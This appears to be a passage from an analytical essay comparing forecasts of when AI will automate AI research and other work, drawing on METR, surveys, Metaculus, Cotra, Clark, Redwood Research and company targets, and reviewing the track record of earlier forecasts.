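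The dates moved again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making research progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, treat this as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, which is a strict form of parity in AI research. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he gave only even odds of reaching this point before 2029.

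This is a large change to base on an estimate for one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR found no clear bottleneck ahead, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The acceleration is also clear only if one counts models that Anthropic has not released. With public models alone, one could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace.

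Data from OpenAI suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside the company with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicts. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because that company has not published comparable figures. METR and Naam could both be right, since they studied different companies and measured different things. Models can improve quickly on benchmarks while the length of the tasks that people can safely hand over to them grows slowly. But replacing researchers depends on those real tasks, so Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt the 2027 forecast.

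### Surveys and prediction platforms

Surveys give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. It counts AI as AGI only if it is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability of that was 80%. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so their unconditional median would be after 2050.

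On the forecasting platform Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it when news arrives. In July 2026, roughly 1,800 forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and about 1,900 expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a kind of Turing test and a video game. The second adds harder tests, such as assembling a model car from instructions. Neither question tests whether AI could run a research laboratory, so both milestones could arrive well before or after parity in AI research.

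In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites the survey's two medians for human-level AI, 2047 and 2116, which are oddly far apart. The earlier date is for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The later date is for machines that can do the same for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour.

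Taken literally, the two milestones should arrive at nearly the same time, because an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions are about what would be feasible. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of writing and programming, while "occupations" makes them think of surgeons, plumbers and whichever job would be hardest to automate. Answers also depended on whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year at which it would reach a given probability. Many respondents probably had no settled forecast and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind. Either median alone is therefore weak evidence about when AI could do all human work.

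Forecasts also depend on who answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a different group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals, in which half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Surveys and platforms don't specify how much participants should assume AI will speed up its own development, so each participant decides whether to include it. A median can therefore combine answers from people who thought carefully about this feedback and people who never considered it.

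### Individual forecasts and company targets

Three of Cotra's six milestones concern AI research. Writing on Planned Obsolescence in 2026, she expected adequacy within a couple of years (roughly 2028). She thought parity might take another couple of years (roughly 2030) and supremacy less than a year more (roughly 2031). The last step is short because of the feedback she expects at parity.

Her three milestones in AI production come later. She expects self-sufficient AI within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said AI would probably outperform the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. She thought that within another year or two, such AI might control enough robots to make more of itself.

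In a post of 5 March 2026, she revised her January forecast of the time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. She had predicted 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, so she raised her guess to over 100 hours. The January forecast had relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, although more recent data showed faster growth. She kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated in 2026, by her 25% threshold. Other forecasters had told her in January that 10% seemed a bit high, but by March she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out full automation that year.

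In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He reaches this figure by judgement after reviewing many benchmarks. The best score on a benchmark for reproducing published research rose from about 21% to 95% in 15 months. On another, AI agents improved small models about half as much as human experts had. Clark concedes that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas but, like Anthropic, thinks it may not need them. The weakness of his evidence is that most of these benchmarks use automatic scoring, which favours AI.

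Redwood Research is less confident, but in 2026 it also moved towards earlier dates, raising its probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. It took some account of feedback, expecting that more useful AI would also speed up progress during the year.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a target helps attract staff and investors, so it is not evidence in the way a forecast is. Still, OpenAI says it met its earlier target of having a research "intern" by September 2026. Anthropic has gone beyond setting a target and predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at around 6%.

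### Definitions and real disagreement

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition | Is feedback included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, extended | 50% time horizon of a working year | November 2027 to May 2030 | Constant doubling time | Only its past effect |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Unclear | Yes, simulated |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Unclear | Yes, simulated |
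| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | As fast as technically feasible | Yes, simulated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Yes, simulated |
| Cotra, 2026 | Adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI research | About 2028, 2030 and 2031 | None stated | Yes, by judgement |
| Cotra, interview | AI better than top experts at all remote work | Early 2030s | None stated | Yes, by judgement |
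| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its successor alone | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated | No explicit estimate |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | None stated | Yes, by judgement |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target | Not stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None stated | Up to each forecaster |
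| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI in non-physical occupations | 2050 | Arrival before 2100 | Up to each expert |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task; every occupation | 2047; 2116 | No major disruption to science | Up to each respondent |

A forecaster's dates depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. Cotra's dates for adequacy and supremacy in AI research are about three years apart, and the dates for Metaculus's two questions are about four years apart. Those gaps are large for anyone who expects the first milestone within two years. In the AI Impacts survey, a change to the question that should hardly have mattered moved the median by 69 years.

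Disagreement is easier to see when people forecast the same thing. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and mostly the same data in April, but their medians for the automated coder were two years apart. Clark's 60% and Redwood Research's 30% both apply to the end of 2028. If the chance of success were the same every year, those figures would imply medians of about 2028 and 2031. Part of that gap may come from different definitions, because an AI system that could build its successor slowly and badly might satisfy Clark's wording without replacing a company's researchers.

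Cotra's date for parity in AI research is about three years later than the one Lifland and colleagues gave in November. She wrote before METR's investigation of Anthropic, so some of this difference may just reflect newer evidence. After reading METR's report, she concluded that AI research at Anthropic had probably already passed the point that the company's policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

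The gap is far wider for office work. Cotra expects AI to beat the best experts at remote work in the early 2030s, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional, a lower standard, only around 2050. The institute's definition may include some non-physical jobs that people can't do remotely, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 15 years. Most of the gap must reflect real disagreement about either how fast AI will improve or whether skill in coding will carry over to other work. For physical work, Cotra's and Lee's forecasts are forty years apart. Forecasters therefore disagree most about the work furthest from coding, where they also have the least data, and a forecast of the obsolescence regime has to cover that work too.

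### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with brains and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and said making them work would take a decade. Within about two months he described new coding agents as a powerful alien tool.

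Progress has mostly been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In April 2026, Kokotajlo put the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By August, after revising the comparison, AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. China had also not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, which was one of the clearest misses. The speed-up of AI research was well behind the scenario in August, yet in November Lifland and colleagues placed it five months ahead. AI research can't have changed that much in three months, so most of the shift must come from METR's new estimate, and another estimate could reverse it.

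Changes to a model can also move a forecast more than new evidence does. AI Futures Project reports that its December 2025 model put the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Most of the shift came from changing how the model treats AI's effect on the speed of research, rather than from new evidence. Lifland had distrusted the earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and his own median was 2030.

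The earlier simulation also shows how uncertain these forecasts are. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that human researchers alone would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any person. In the scenario, this takes three months because AI makes research 25 times as fast at the start and 250 times as fast by the end. But the 80% range for the 19-year estimate is 2.3 to 380 years. If the speed-up rose steadily between the same two values, the step would take about two weeks at the low end of that range and about six years at the high end.

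Other forecasts have been too cautious. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of at most 1.3 in 2026, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a reason to expect a date earlier than 2050, though benchmark scores don't show how much earlier.

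The median forecasts that Epoch AI examined for 2025 were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. These forecasters also tended to expect human-level AI early. Their success lends some support to their judgement, but forecasting next year's test scores is much easier than forecasting the date of full automation.

In August 2026, Cotra scored ten of her predictions for the year in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. With more than four months left, AI had done two of the easier tasks and probably a third. It had arguably done one of the harder ones by producing new mathematics good enough for a top journal. She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was far ahead in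 mathematics, but no AI had come close to organising a wedding for a hundred guests.

She decided not to mechanically raise her probabilities for automated AI research in response, because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and those are also easier for AI. The same bias affects most forecasting records, since nobody can score a prediction about work that has no clear test of success.
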